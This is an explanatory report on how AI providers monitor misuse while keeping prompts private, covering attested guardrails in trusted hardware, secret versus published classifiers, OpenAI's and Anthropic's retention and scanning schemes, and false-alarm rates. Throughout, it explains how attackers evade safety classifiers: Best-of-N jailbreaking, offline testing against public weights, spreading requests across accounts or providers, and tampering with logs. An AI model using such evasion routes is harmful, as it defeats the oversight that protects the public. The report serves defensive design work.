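The measurement would not match if the developer had changed the guardrail, and the hash would not match if the developer had altered the response. The researchers tried both changes and also altered single bytes of the signed document. The user's check detected all 210 attempts. This shows that the implementation works as intended, although hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes. The researchers did not attempt a physical attack on the TEE.

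They tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. With Llama Guard 3 as the safety classifier, classification took 547 milliseconds inside the TEE and 421 outside it, and the agent took 2.8 seconds to write a response instead of 2.1. With a fact-checking guardrail, the checks took 28% longer and the responses 25% longer. Creating the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and verifying it took 5 milliseconds.

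Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the Llama Guard tests, but the average of all four results is about 30%. The times also varied greatly between requests, probably in part because the wrapper called outside services for its models. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the overhead for a provider that runs everything in its own data centre. The Amazon server with the TEE cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for a small ordinary server that could run the agent. Most of this difference comes from the memory that the TEE needs, and the difference would matter less to a provider that already pays for GPUs.

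Relying on outside services also limits the proof. The wrapper sent text over the internet to a service that ran Llama Guard, so the signed document proves that the wrapper called the service, but not which model the service ran. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust that service. The system doesn't hide messages from the developer, who Jin and colleagues assume can read them anyway. To protect the hospital engineer's question, a provider would have to run both the model and the classifier inside attested hardware.

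A proof that a guardrail ran does not show that its answer was right. In the tests, Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, so the other 46% could have passed with a valid proof. Of the examples it flagged as unsafe, 59% were unsafe. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that evades it. If the wrapper has a flaw, the private agent might run commands inside the TEE that bypass the check. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to load only prompts and other material that cannot run as a program.

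With a hosted model, the person suspected of misuse is often the user, and someone who wants help with malware has no interest in proof that a classifier worked. A regulator might want that proof, and could check the signature and measurement on an attestation document without seeing the conversation, since the document contains only a hash of it. But a regulator could guess a short message by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results, so the hash would also need to include a secret random number.

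### Published or secret classifiers

Proof-of-Guardrail depends on a public guardrail, because users have to know what the measurement represents. But a provider of a hosted model has a reason to keep its classifier secret. Anyone with the weights can test attacks offline, as with a classifier on a phone, and calculate which wording changes would lower the score fastest. Without the weights, an attacker has to experiment on the live service, where failed attempts can raise alerts.

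Keeping the classifier secret therefore protects the provider much better if repeated attempts to get past it have consequences for the attacker. If the TEE reports nothing about refusals and the provider cannot link requests, an attacker can experiment on the live service almost as freely as on a local copy of the classifier.

Users have an equally good reason to want the classifier's weights published, because they cannot otherwise find out whether a classifier that is supposed to detect weapons research also flags texts about trade unions. But even published weights do not directly show what a classifier targets, so researchers would have to run it on thousands of texts about unions and look for unexpected alerts. They could still miss a target that responds only to an unusual phrase, the kind of hidden target Abelson and colleagues warn about. Publication probably helps attackers more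 than inspectors, because an attacker needs only one prompt that evades the classifier, while an inspector has to rule out every hidden target.

Some classifiers are easier to inspect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with the text it judges, so the provider can change what it looks for by rewriting the policy. If the measurement covers the policy, users can read what the classifier is supposed to detect. The weights are already public, though, so attackers can practise evading the classifier.

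Publishing a probe is less dangerous because its weights are of little use to an attacker who doesn't have the model and so can't compute the activations. Outside inspectors without the model have the same difficulty.

A provider could also let a few independent auditors examine the secret classifier and put a hash of it in the transparency log. Users could then confirm that the classifier in the TEE is the one the auditors saw. They would still have to trust the auditors, as Apple's users would have had to trust the organisations that compiled its list of images. Publishing each classifier once it is replaced would let others check the auditors' work, but attacks on the old version might also work on the new one.

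### A public wrapper around a secret classifier

A provider can adapt the Proof-of-Guardrail design by making the wrapper public and keeping the classifier secret. The wrapper decrypts the classifier's weights inside the TEE and gives the classifier one exchange at a time. The classifier has no access to the network, the disk or the user's account. The wrapper accepts only a value from a short published list, such as "allowed" or "cyber misuse, severe", and discards any other output. As with the private agent in Jin and colleagues' system, the secret part must be data that a public program processes, because secret code might bypass the restrictions.

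Users could then verify the limit on what the classifier can reveal, although they couldn't see how it makes decisions. The transparency log could contain a hash of the secret weights, so the provider could not give one person a special classifier without leaving a record. This is much better than a completely secret classifier, which might copy out entire conversations.

Limiting each output is not enough, because a classifier built to leak data can spread it across many outputs. If it can send one of 31 values after every exchange, it could transmit a 16-digit card number in 11 exchanges. The wrapper can prevent this by allowing only one signal per session. It could also stop sending signals when alerts become unusually frequent, such as when a classifier that normally flags one exchange in 2,000 starts flagging one in 100, and wait until auditors have examined the classifier. But a group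 of attackers could then silence the alerts by sending many harmful prompts at once, and a classifier aimed at a small group of dissidents would raise too few alerts to trigger this safeguard.

The wrapper could also show users every signal it sends about them. The engineer could then see that a question had caused an alert and either explain the question to the provider or complain. But an attacker could use the same notices to find prompts that cause no alert. Delaying the notices by a few weeks would slow the attacker down and still let innocent users find out.

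The wrapper can limit the damage from a bad classifier and make some kinds of abuse visible, but it cannot verify that the classifier flags the right things. To check that, someone outside the provider still has to test the secret part.

### Private Processing, Incognito Chat and Confer

Companies that already run AI in TEEs balance privacy and enforcement differently. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features for WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes Meta's promise of an environment in which "no one, not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read the messages. To keep that promise, a classifier that examines the messages on Meta's servers has to run inside the TEE.

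Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an anonymous credential and an outside relay that, much like Apple's, hide who sent a request. A classifier can still refuse a request or end a session, but Meta can't link an alert to an account. This is reasonable for summaries, since summarizing messages that someone already has is unlikely to help them much with a crime.

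The classifier has more to prevent in Meta's Incognito Chat (2026), because people can ask the assistant for instructions they don't already have. If Meta separates these chats from accounts as thoroughly as it does in Private Processing, the classifier's refusal is the only safeguard, and a user can keep trying after each refusal.

Confer, an assistant created by Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike and marketed mainly on privacy, runs open-weight models in a TEE. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these models and run them without a classifier. A strict check at Confer would therefore do less to prevent serious misuse than the same check on a more capable model available only through its provider. It would still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves.

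### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI has to combine this kind of privacy with safeguards for some of the most capable models available. It introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, and on 25 November Altman announced that a small group of business customers had begun testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system processes prompts and responses in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", which should keep even OpenAI's engineers from reading them. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, compares the approach to Apple's handling of Siri requests in the cloud.

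According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), OpenAI's product page describes using confidential computing and strict, verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. The page presents Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for automated misuse checks without staff access to content, as a separate part of the same package. This description doesn't establish where the checks on a Private Inference session run. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported on 26 November that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical implementation.

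Even a statement that the checks run before the prompt reaches the model would not show where they run. A TEE can decrypt a prompt and classify it before starting the model, which would keep the engineer's question hidden from OpenAI. An ordinary server can also classify the prompt before passing it to the TEE, and then OpenAI could read the question.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says that, under Private Safety Processing, the company's staff have no copy of the decryption keys and receive only a narrow signal about the type of activity. These promises are consistent only with a check inside protected hardware. If an ordinary server decrypted every prompt for the classifier, engineers with access to that server could read the prompts, even if the data were isolated while the model ran. The classifier could keep these promises in the model's trusted execution environment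 (TEE) or in a separate one, and probes in the model's TEE could supplement it.

Customers could verify the classifier's position if OpenAI published the code that handles a prompt after decryption and before it reaches the model, the measurements of every machine involved, and the complete list of signals that can leave the environment. OpenAI could do this without revealing the classifier's weights. Faisal reports that OpenAI is still adding confidential-computing capacity and has given no date for general release, so most of its customers cannot use Private Inference yet and the test remains small.

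## Detecting misuse across sessions without readable logs

A safety classifier inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can read every exchange and still miss an attack whose parts each look harmless. Detecting such an attack across sessions requires retaining information about earlier requests and linking them so the parts can be examined together.

### Twenty requests that each look harmless

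In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a case that Anthropic cited from a September 2026 threat intelligence report. Attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations, divided the tasks among several AI agents, and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If an agent only had to sort a list of servers, for example, its session would have contained little for a classifier to flag.

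An invented case shows how much such parts can reveal together. Suppose the odds that a given user is an attacker are 1 in 100,000, and a question about flaws in remote-access software is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the question:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that an attacker would send the request divided by the chance that an honest user would. Here it is 2, so one request raises the odds that the user is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, far too low to justify any action. If the same user sends 20 such requests and each is independent evidence, the odds double 20 times. That multiplies the starting odds by 1,048,576, which brings them to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

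The attacker can prevent this by keeping the monitor from seeing the requests together.

| How the attacker sends the 20 requests | Requests the monitor can combine | Odds for each group |
|---|---|---|
| From one account, within a month | 20 | About 10 to 1 |
| Ten to each of two providers | 10 | About 1 in 98 |
| Evenly over 90 days, with logs kept for 30 | About 7 | About 1 in 780 |
| From 20 accounts that nobody can link | 1 | 2 in 100,000 |

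Making the single-request classifier stricter does not solve the problem. If 10% of attackers' requests and 5% of honest users' requests resemble the question about remote access, a classifier that refused all such requests would refuse honest requests at 100 times the refusal rate Anthropic reports for its latest Constitutional Classifiers.

Repeated attempts can themselves be evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Even if each variation has only a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. Keeping count of the refusals can reveal the attack before it succeeds.

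### What the independence assumption hides

The figure of 10 to 1 holds only if each request is independent evidence. In practice, one person's requests have common causes, especially the person's job. Suppose one honest user in 1,000 works in security and asks these questions as often as an attacker does. There are then about 100 such users for every attacker, and the monitor cannot tell them apart from their requests, whether it sees 20 or 200. The chance that a user with this pattern is an attacker therefore never rises above about 1 in 100, and the hospital's engineer is one of the honest users. To do better, the monitor needs another kind of evidence, such as whether the hospital owns the server in question, which the hospital knows but the provider may not.

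The assumption can also make the odds too low. Many honest people ask which remote-access product an organisation uses or how a flaw in that product works, but few ask both about a hospital that doesn't employ them. A monitor that scores the two questions separately and multiplies the results gives the combination no extra weight. It would have to compare the texts to do so.

Multiplying scores is not enough, so a provider has to store more than a running total for each account. With only a total, the provider could add 1 for every doubling of the odds and raise an alert at 20 without storing any prompts. But it could not tell from the total whether two requests fit together, or recalculate the total when a better classifier became available. Nobody could check later why an account had reached 20, either. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes the general point in CBINEWS's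 *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time if it remembers nothing over time.

### Unlinkability against monitoring

Several private AI systems are designed so that their operators cannot connect a request to a user, a property called unlinkability. Apple and Meta, for example, use outside relays and anonymous credentials to achieve this. A post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, introduces a standard called OpenPCC, which is based on the principle that users "must remain anonymous" so that nobody can identify or target them. The standard also covers indirect clues to a customer's identity, such as payments and the timing of API calls.

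Anonymous credentials still let such a service turn away unauthorized users. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* describes Privacy Pass as the most widely deployed standard for them, with versions at Cloudflare, Apple and Google. Each request uses up one token, which doesn't identify the user.

Tokens can limit how many requests a person makes. If each person gets 100 tokens a day, sending 300 variations of a forbidden prompt would take three days. But the service still couldn't tell that one person had sent all 300. A limit low enough to hinder an attacker would also hinder a hospital whose software calls the model thousands of times a day.

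The conflict between detecting misuse and protecting privacy is hard to avoid because monitors and snoopers both benefit from linking a user's requests. Linking 20 requests can raise the odds of catching an attacker from 2 in 100,000 to 10 to 1, but it can also turn 20 questions that each reveal little about a patient into a medical history. A system can still restrict who sees the links. A program in a TEE could group requests by account, keep the grouping to itself, and report an account only when its score passed a threshold, much as Apple's photo scanner would have revealed nothing below 30 matches. Users would then have to trust the TEE with the links between their requests, which an unlinkable system gives to no one.

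OpenAI and Anthropic use a simpler method for their business customers. They link requests through the customer's account and restrict access to the stored text.

### OpenAI's retention options

OpenAI describes six arrangements in its guide to API data. Under the default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for 30 days, but may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

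Customers can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR), both of which leave prompts and responses out of those logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring lets the customer keep using features that save content, such as stored conversations. ZDR prevents the main text endpoints from saving responses, but some other features may still save content. For example, if the hospital's software uploads a document through the files endpoint, OpenAI may keep it until somebody deletes it. Customers with either arrangement become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

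ZDR with Private Safety Processing adds a store of past exchanges under the customer's control, so that automated systems have something to compare.

OpenAI can also impose two arrangements on customers approved for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring by telling them in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes them from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it when it considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

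| Arrangement | Where the content is kept | Who holds the keys | Whether OpenAI's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes, authorised staff |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Not in the monitoring logs, though some features save it at OpenAI | OpenAI, for saved content | Not through the monitoring logs |
| ZDR | Nowhere after processing, on eligible features | Nobody, as no content remains | No |
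| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer | No, unless the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | OpenAI's guide does not specify | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI, since its reviewers can read it | Yes |

The exception for images that may show child abuse applies under every arrangement.

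Private Retention may not keep everything. OpenAI says in its description of one of its newer endpoints that the policy allows it to retain flagged content and a sample of requests. That is enough to look more closely at requests that already seem suspicious, but a sample is poorly suited to finding an attack made of requests that each look innocent. If OpenAI kept one unflagged request in ten, the monitor would have on average two of the attacker's 20, and the odds would be 4 in 100,000.

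### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, when early customers were testing it, and planned to begin a wider rollout in September. By late November, OpenAI's API guide listed it among the retention options. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

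OpenAI's preview gives the following sequence.

1. A request arrives, and the existing classifiers judge it by itself, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
2. The content goes into storage. This is either infrastructure that the customer controls or, in an option that OpenAI was still developing in August, OpenAI's own storage with encryption keys that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
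4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity but no content. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides from the category and severity whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to send OpenAI some of the content.

The preview and OpenAI's API guide do not explain how the scanning program gets the key, which machine it runs on, or whether customers can check it by remote attestation. For technical details, the API guide refers customers to a white paper and a setup guide.

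One existing OpenAI product uses keys that belong to the customer. According to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, the product uses envelope encryption, in which one key protects another. OpenAI's systems generate a data key and encrypt the content with it. The customer's key service then encrypts the data key under a master key that OpenAI never sees, and OpenAI's systems store the encrypted data key. To read the content again, they need the customer's service to decrypt the data key. OpenAI therefore requires permission to use the service for both encryption and decryption at any time.

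The customer can withdraw this permission, after which OpenAI could use only the data keys it still held in readable form. Until then, OpenAI's software can obtain the data keys and read the content. Private Safety Processing may release keys differently, but any scanner that reads stored prompts needs them in plaintext, so "keys controlled by the customer" cannot mean that only the customer can decrypt.

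Where the scanner runs matters as much as it does for a classifier that reads live prompts. A TEE would keep OpenAI's engineers from reading the sessions during a scan only if the customer's key service released keys only to that TEE. A scanner on the customer's own machines would keep OpenAI from reading them at all, but the customer could switch it off.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic at first took the opposite approach with its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, it required customers with zero data retention (ZDR) to give it up if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and to let prompts and responses be stored for 30 days. The rule applied on Anthropic's own service and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data stayed in the cloud company's systems. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept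 those conversations.

Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only over many requests, including Best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage, and campaigns that steal data for extortion. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later added the theft of an enterprise customer's credentials, which is hard to notice without a record of normal traffic for comparison.

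By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could read them, and each access was recorded in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Eligible customers could supply their own encryption keys.

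Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". In the same report, Anthropic warned of a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar policy. OpenAI did not, and previewed Private Safety Processing ten weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect.

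The data retention requirement is still the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under it, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. Only eligible customers are exempt, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presents Anthropic's September announcement of an alternative as a reversal. Exempt customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications until they move to the new system, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption.

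Anthropic had said that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it was not sufficient, but it does roughly that for exempt customers. Its real-time classifiers remain on for them. Large companies with legal contracts are probably less likely to misuse a model than the average account, but their risk of stolen credentials is no smaller.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced the alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries whose rules limit who may see certain documents.

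EFS keeps the 30-day requirement but moves the data to the customer's own cloud account. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. Temporary copies exist outside the customer's storage, but Abdullahi reports that the system deletes them promptly. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the customer holds the encryption keys for the stored data. He said that Anthropic software, run by the cloud service, does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the data. The scans check a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

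When a scan finds something, it produces a "Safety Case", which according to Abdullahi includes harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer can feed Safety Cases into its usual security software, and its own staff investigate them. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the transcripts. Because a scan reads stored exchanges, it cannot block the answer that completes an attack, so real-time classifiers are still needed for that.

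Reports differ on how much the customer can read. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame reports that the safety records are in a protected format that the team cannot read directly. Both can be true if the team uses the identifiers to find the same conversations in the company's other records. A hospital that kept no such records would have little to investigate after receiving an alert.

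EFS is not yet available on Microsoft's cloud, though it is due there later. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the main interface for messages, but not automatically uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, or sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts. Customer-owned storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfers.

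Anthropic and OpenAI now offer large customers much the same arrangement, in which the customer keeps the text and the provider gets an alert. In August, Gogia described Anthropic as wanting enough content to investigate a case itself and OpenAI as leaving the case with the customer. EFS has largely removed that difference for customers who adopt it.

### Staff access and system access

OpenAI promises that its personnel cannot see the content, and Anthropic promises that EFS needs no review by its employees. Both promises cover only people, as the name "Eyes Off" accurately implied. They still allow the companies' software to read everything, and neither monitor could work without that access.

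The distinction matters because people control the software. An engineer who can change the scanner, or an intruder who takes over that engineer's account, could make it copy out prompts. A government could press the company to search for something other than misuse. None of this requires an employee to have routine access to the logs, and the customer might see nothing unusual. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* explains that the customer's cloud records every operation Anthropic performs with the customer's key, but those records don't show what a program does with the data after decrypting it.

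EFS makes such abuse harder by dividing control. Anthropic writes the scanning software, the cloud service runs it, and the customer holds the key, so an Anthropic engineer cannot open the stored records alone. The engineer could still release a new version that reported more than it should, unless someone else examined each version first. The division applies only to stored records. The model and the real-time classifiers still read every prompt when it arrives, so protecting the prompt at that point requires something like Private Inference.

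Google uses a stricter rule for releasing keys, for a different purpose. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how the company studies transcripts from users of its Recorder app who have agreed to help improve it. The app encrypts the transcripts to a key store that runs in a TEE. The key store allows decryption only by processing steps that Google has approved in advance and whose software is verified by attestation. A small language model in a TEE then sorts the transcripts by topic so that Google can count topics across many users.

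A misuse monitor could use the same rule for releasing keys as Google's system, but it would have to identify individual accounts, whereas Google's system produces statistics. If a customer's key service decrypted only for a scanner whose measurement appeared in a transparency log, that scanner would be the only program at the provider able to read the stored text. Outsiders could check which signals the scanner was able to send.

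Tetali argued in a talk at the USENIX Security conference that such technology offers "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Two of the challenges he named, software updates and incidents, are especially difficult for a monitor. Attackers change their methods, so the monitor needs new detection rules, and each one may require a new measurement that customers accept. If the monitor suddenly flagged one customer in 100, engineers would normally read some of the flagged text to find the fault, but here they could not.

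### A customer who controls the storage

Both systems work best when the customer wants to catch the misuse. A bank whose API key has been stolen, or a hospital with a dishonest employee, has good reason to keep the logs intact and take alerts seriously.

A front company set up by criminals has the opposite interest, as does an intruder who steals a customer's cloud administrator account and API key. The intruder then controls the storage without the customer's knowledge. Either could delete the records, replace them with harmless ones, or withdraw the scanner's permission to use the encryption key.

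The provider can make such tampering detectable without keeping any content. It can compute a running hash over the encrypted records as it writes them, just as a TEE does with software at start-up. If the attacker deletes, changes or reorders any record, the scanner will compute a different final value from the one the provider holds. If the provider starts a new running hash each day so that old records can expire, it would store 30 hashes of 32 bytes for each customer, less than a kilobyte in total. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement describes such a check.

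The protected format that Exame reports may also help. If the customer cannot read the records, an attacker cannot easily pick out the incriminating ones and may have to delete a whole day's records. If the customer also holds a key, each record could be encrypted twice, so that reading it requires both the customer's key and one that only the scanner can use.

Detecting a deletion does not recover the evidence. Storage also fails for innocent reasons, so the provider has to decide how to interpret a gap in the records. It could stop answering requests until the scanner worked again. This would make the monitor hard to switch off, but a misconfigured storage account could then cut a hospital off from the model. A one-day grace period would give the hospital time to fix the problem, but it would also give an attacker a day without monitoring.

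Alerts raise a similar problem. Suppose a scan flags cyber misuse and the provider asks the customer about it. A hospital whose engineer was testing its own software would call it a false alarm. A criminal front company would say the same, so the answer does little to help the provider tell them apart. The provider must then decide whether to close the account based on the alert's category and perhaps its severity, without seeing what the person wrote. Closing accounts on every alert would cut off innocent customers, but if the provider waits for evidence, an attacker can withhold it.

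Providers rely partly on choosing their customers. OpenAI approves each organisation before granting ZDR, and Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, so a front company would first have to pass as a legitimate business. OpenAI can also place a suspected customer on Safety Retention and have people read what its classifiers flag. But it must give written notice first, which warns the customer, and Safety Retention captures only what the customer sends afterwards.

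Attackers can also spread their work over several customers. If each customer's records are stored in its own account under its own key, a scan of one account covers only that customer's traffic. Someone with stolen credentials from four companies could send five of the 20 requests through each, leaving the odds at 32 in 100,000 in each account. The provider could detect the pattern if each scanner also reported weak suspicions, with some detail that linked them, such as a fingerprint of the attacker's software. Each addition would expand the safety signal, and honest customers agreed to the monitoring because that signal was small.

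## Alerts, human review and legal reporting

### How much a small signal can reveal

Customers can accept automated monitoring more easily if the provider receives only a short alert, but short alerts can still reveal a great deal. Suppose a classifier in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can send one of 16 categories with one of four severities, or no alert. It then has 16 × 4 + 1 = 65 possible verdicts, and a verdict carries on average at most

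log2(65) ≈ 6 bits

A classifier built to leak text could use this whole range. A thousand verdicts would carry about 6,000 bits, or 750 eight-bit characters, which is enough for a patient's name, address, diagnosis and medication. If the classifier can also choose which second of a minute to send an alert in, the timing can carry almost six more bits per alert. A careful design therefore sends alerts at fixed times.

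An honest classifier reveals far less than the limit. If it raises an alert in one session in 1,000, a verdict carries less than 0.02 bits on average, because it is nearly always "no alert". But a rare alert can reveal far more than the average. Suppose an official wants to know who has been in contact with a certain journalist, and persuades the provider to make the classifier flag her name. If 20 of 100 million sessions mention her, the alerts let the official ignore all the others, even though no text has left the TEE.

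*SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer's 2023 survey of 119 works on moderating encrypted content, defines this weakness formally. A system has "full client privacy" if moderation gives outsiders no new information. It has "partial client privacy" if it keeps everything confidential except a defined class of messages, such as those a classifier flags. The protection depends on who defines the class. Scheffler and Mayer warn that an arbitrary or corrupted class could make the whole channel effectively unencrypted. An alert without text exposes less than their definition allows, but in the journalist's case the official needs only the alert.

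### False alarms when misuse is rare

Suppose a provider handles 100 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 95% of the dangerous sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second, independent check then keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
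| Flagged by the first check | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

The first check wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions. Harmless sessions are so much more common than harmful ones that more than 99% of its alerts are false. If a person needs five minutes to read a conversation, reviewing these alerts would take about 1,050 people working eight hours a day, or 20 people if they reviewed only the alerts that remain after the second check.

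The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on similar examples might both mistake the hospital engineer's security test for an attack. If the second check kept 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, only 8% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

Many published classifiers are less accurate than the one in this example. Scheffler and Mayer found typical false-positive rates of 1% to 10% for machine-learning systems, most of them built for other jobs such as filtering spam. Matching images against a list is far more precise. Scheffler and Mayer estimate that the best perceptual hash would wrongly flag about 135 of the 4.5 billion harmless images shared on WhatsApp each day. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse 0.05% of production traffic, which shows that text classifiers can improve a great deal, though these focus on a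 narrow range of subjects.

A provider that cannot read the flagged text can still choose a response that suits the error rate. Closing every account still flagged after the second check would punish about 1,000 innocent people a day, and a short suspension would do less harm. OpenAI has introduced a 24-hour suspension of ChatGPT for people flagged for seeking sexual material involving children, with longer restrictions, account closure and police reports for repeated violations, according to Business Standard.

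### What human reviewers contribute

On ordinary services, people can check what the classifiers flag. According to *Transparency and content moderation*, OpenAI's team may review flagged content, and the company considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones when deciding how to respond. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes using automated systems together with human review.

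Business customers want strict limits on such access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk spent months working on this with Anthropic. The group includes the security chiefs of several large banks. Its president said the eight had defined, among other things, "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

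Without a human reader, the provider loses a way to correct alerts that put a conversation in the wrong category. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which a classifier judges a text against several policies and scores only if it gets every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's best internal classifier scored 52.2%. The test is strict, since a classifier that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. But a provider that sees only the category cannot tell that "weapons" should have been "fiction about weapons".

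Appeals also become harder. The provider could run a second classifier, but it might repeat the first one's mistake. The user could send a copy of the conversation, but could edit it first. A TEE could sign a hash of each exchange, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, so that the provider could later confirm that the copy was genuine.

A user who wins an appeal may soon be wrongly flagged again. Scheffler and Mayer found little technical work on notifying users or handling appeals, and they point out that simply adding a wrongly flagged message to a list of exceptions raises privacy and efficiency problems. The hospital's engineer, for example, will probably ask a similar question next week. To avoid another false alert, the provider would have to record an exception on the account, and anyone who could see that record would learn that the engineer asks about break-ins.

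A category and a severity are also poor evidence of a crime. Police who receive only the label "violence, severe" cannot tell whether the user was writing a thriller or planning an attack. Whether anyone at the company viewed the content can also matter in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had viewed them. Other appeals courts had ruled differently in similar cases.

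Finally, reviewers discover new methods of attack by reading what attackers write. Providers can find some of these methods by testing their own products. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people create and distribute spam. The company developed new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. However, such tests cover only the attacks that testers think of. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, a legal analysis of Meta's Incognito Chat, Christakis and Swire (2026) expect some improvements to be slower and less precise when a provider cannot see how people use its model.

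### Letting the customer or the user share the text

With customer-held storage, both OpenAI and Anthropic leave it to the customer to investigate alerts. OpenAI suggests that customers might share text to appeal a decision, explain legitimate activity or support an investigation into verified abuse.

If users choose whether to share flagged conversations with the provider, it will see an unrepresentative selection of cases, because a criminal will share nothing. But refusing to share is weak evidence of guilt, because a hospital, for example, may have to keep a conversation confidential if it mentions a patient. People with personal accounts have no security department to investigate for them.

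Messaging platforms that cannot read messages rely heavily on reports from recipients. In Scheffler and Mayer's survey, a third of the systems that do not sit on a network path use such reports. Message franking lets platforms verify these reports.

1. Alice's app picks a random key and uses it to compute a commitment, a short value that fixes the content of her message without revealing it.
2. The app encrypts the message and the random key for Bob, and sends the ciphertext and the commitment through the platform.
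3. The platform uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag that covers the commitment, Alice's identity and the time. It passes everything on to Bob.
4. Bob's app decrypts the message and rejects it if it does not match the commitment.
5. If the message is abusive, Bob can send the platform the message, the random key, the commitment and the tag. The platform checks that they match.

Bob can report any message from Alice that his app accepts, but he cannot frame her with an invented one, because he cannot produce the platform's tag for it. The platform learns nothing about a message's content unless Bob reports it. Alice loses some protection, because she can no longer plausibly deny to the platform that she sent a reported message.

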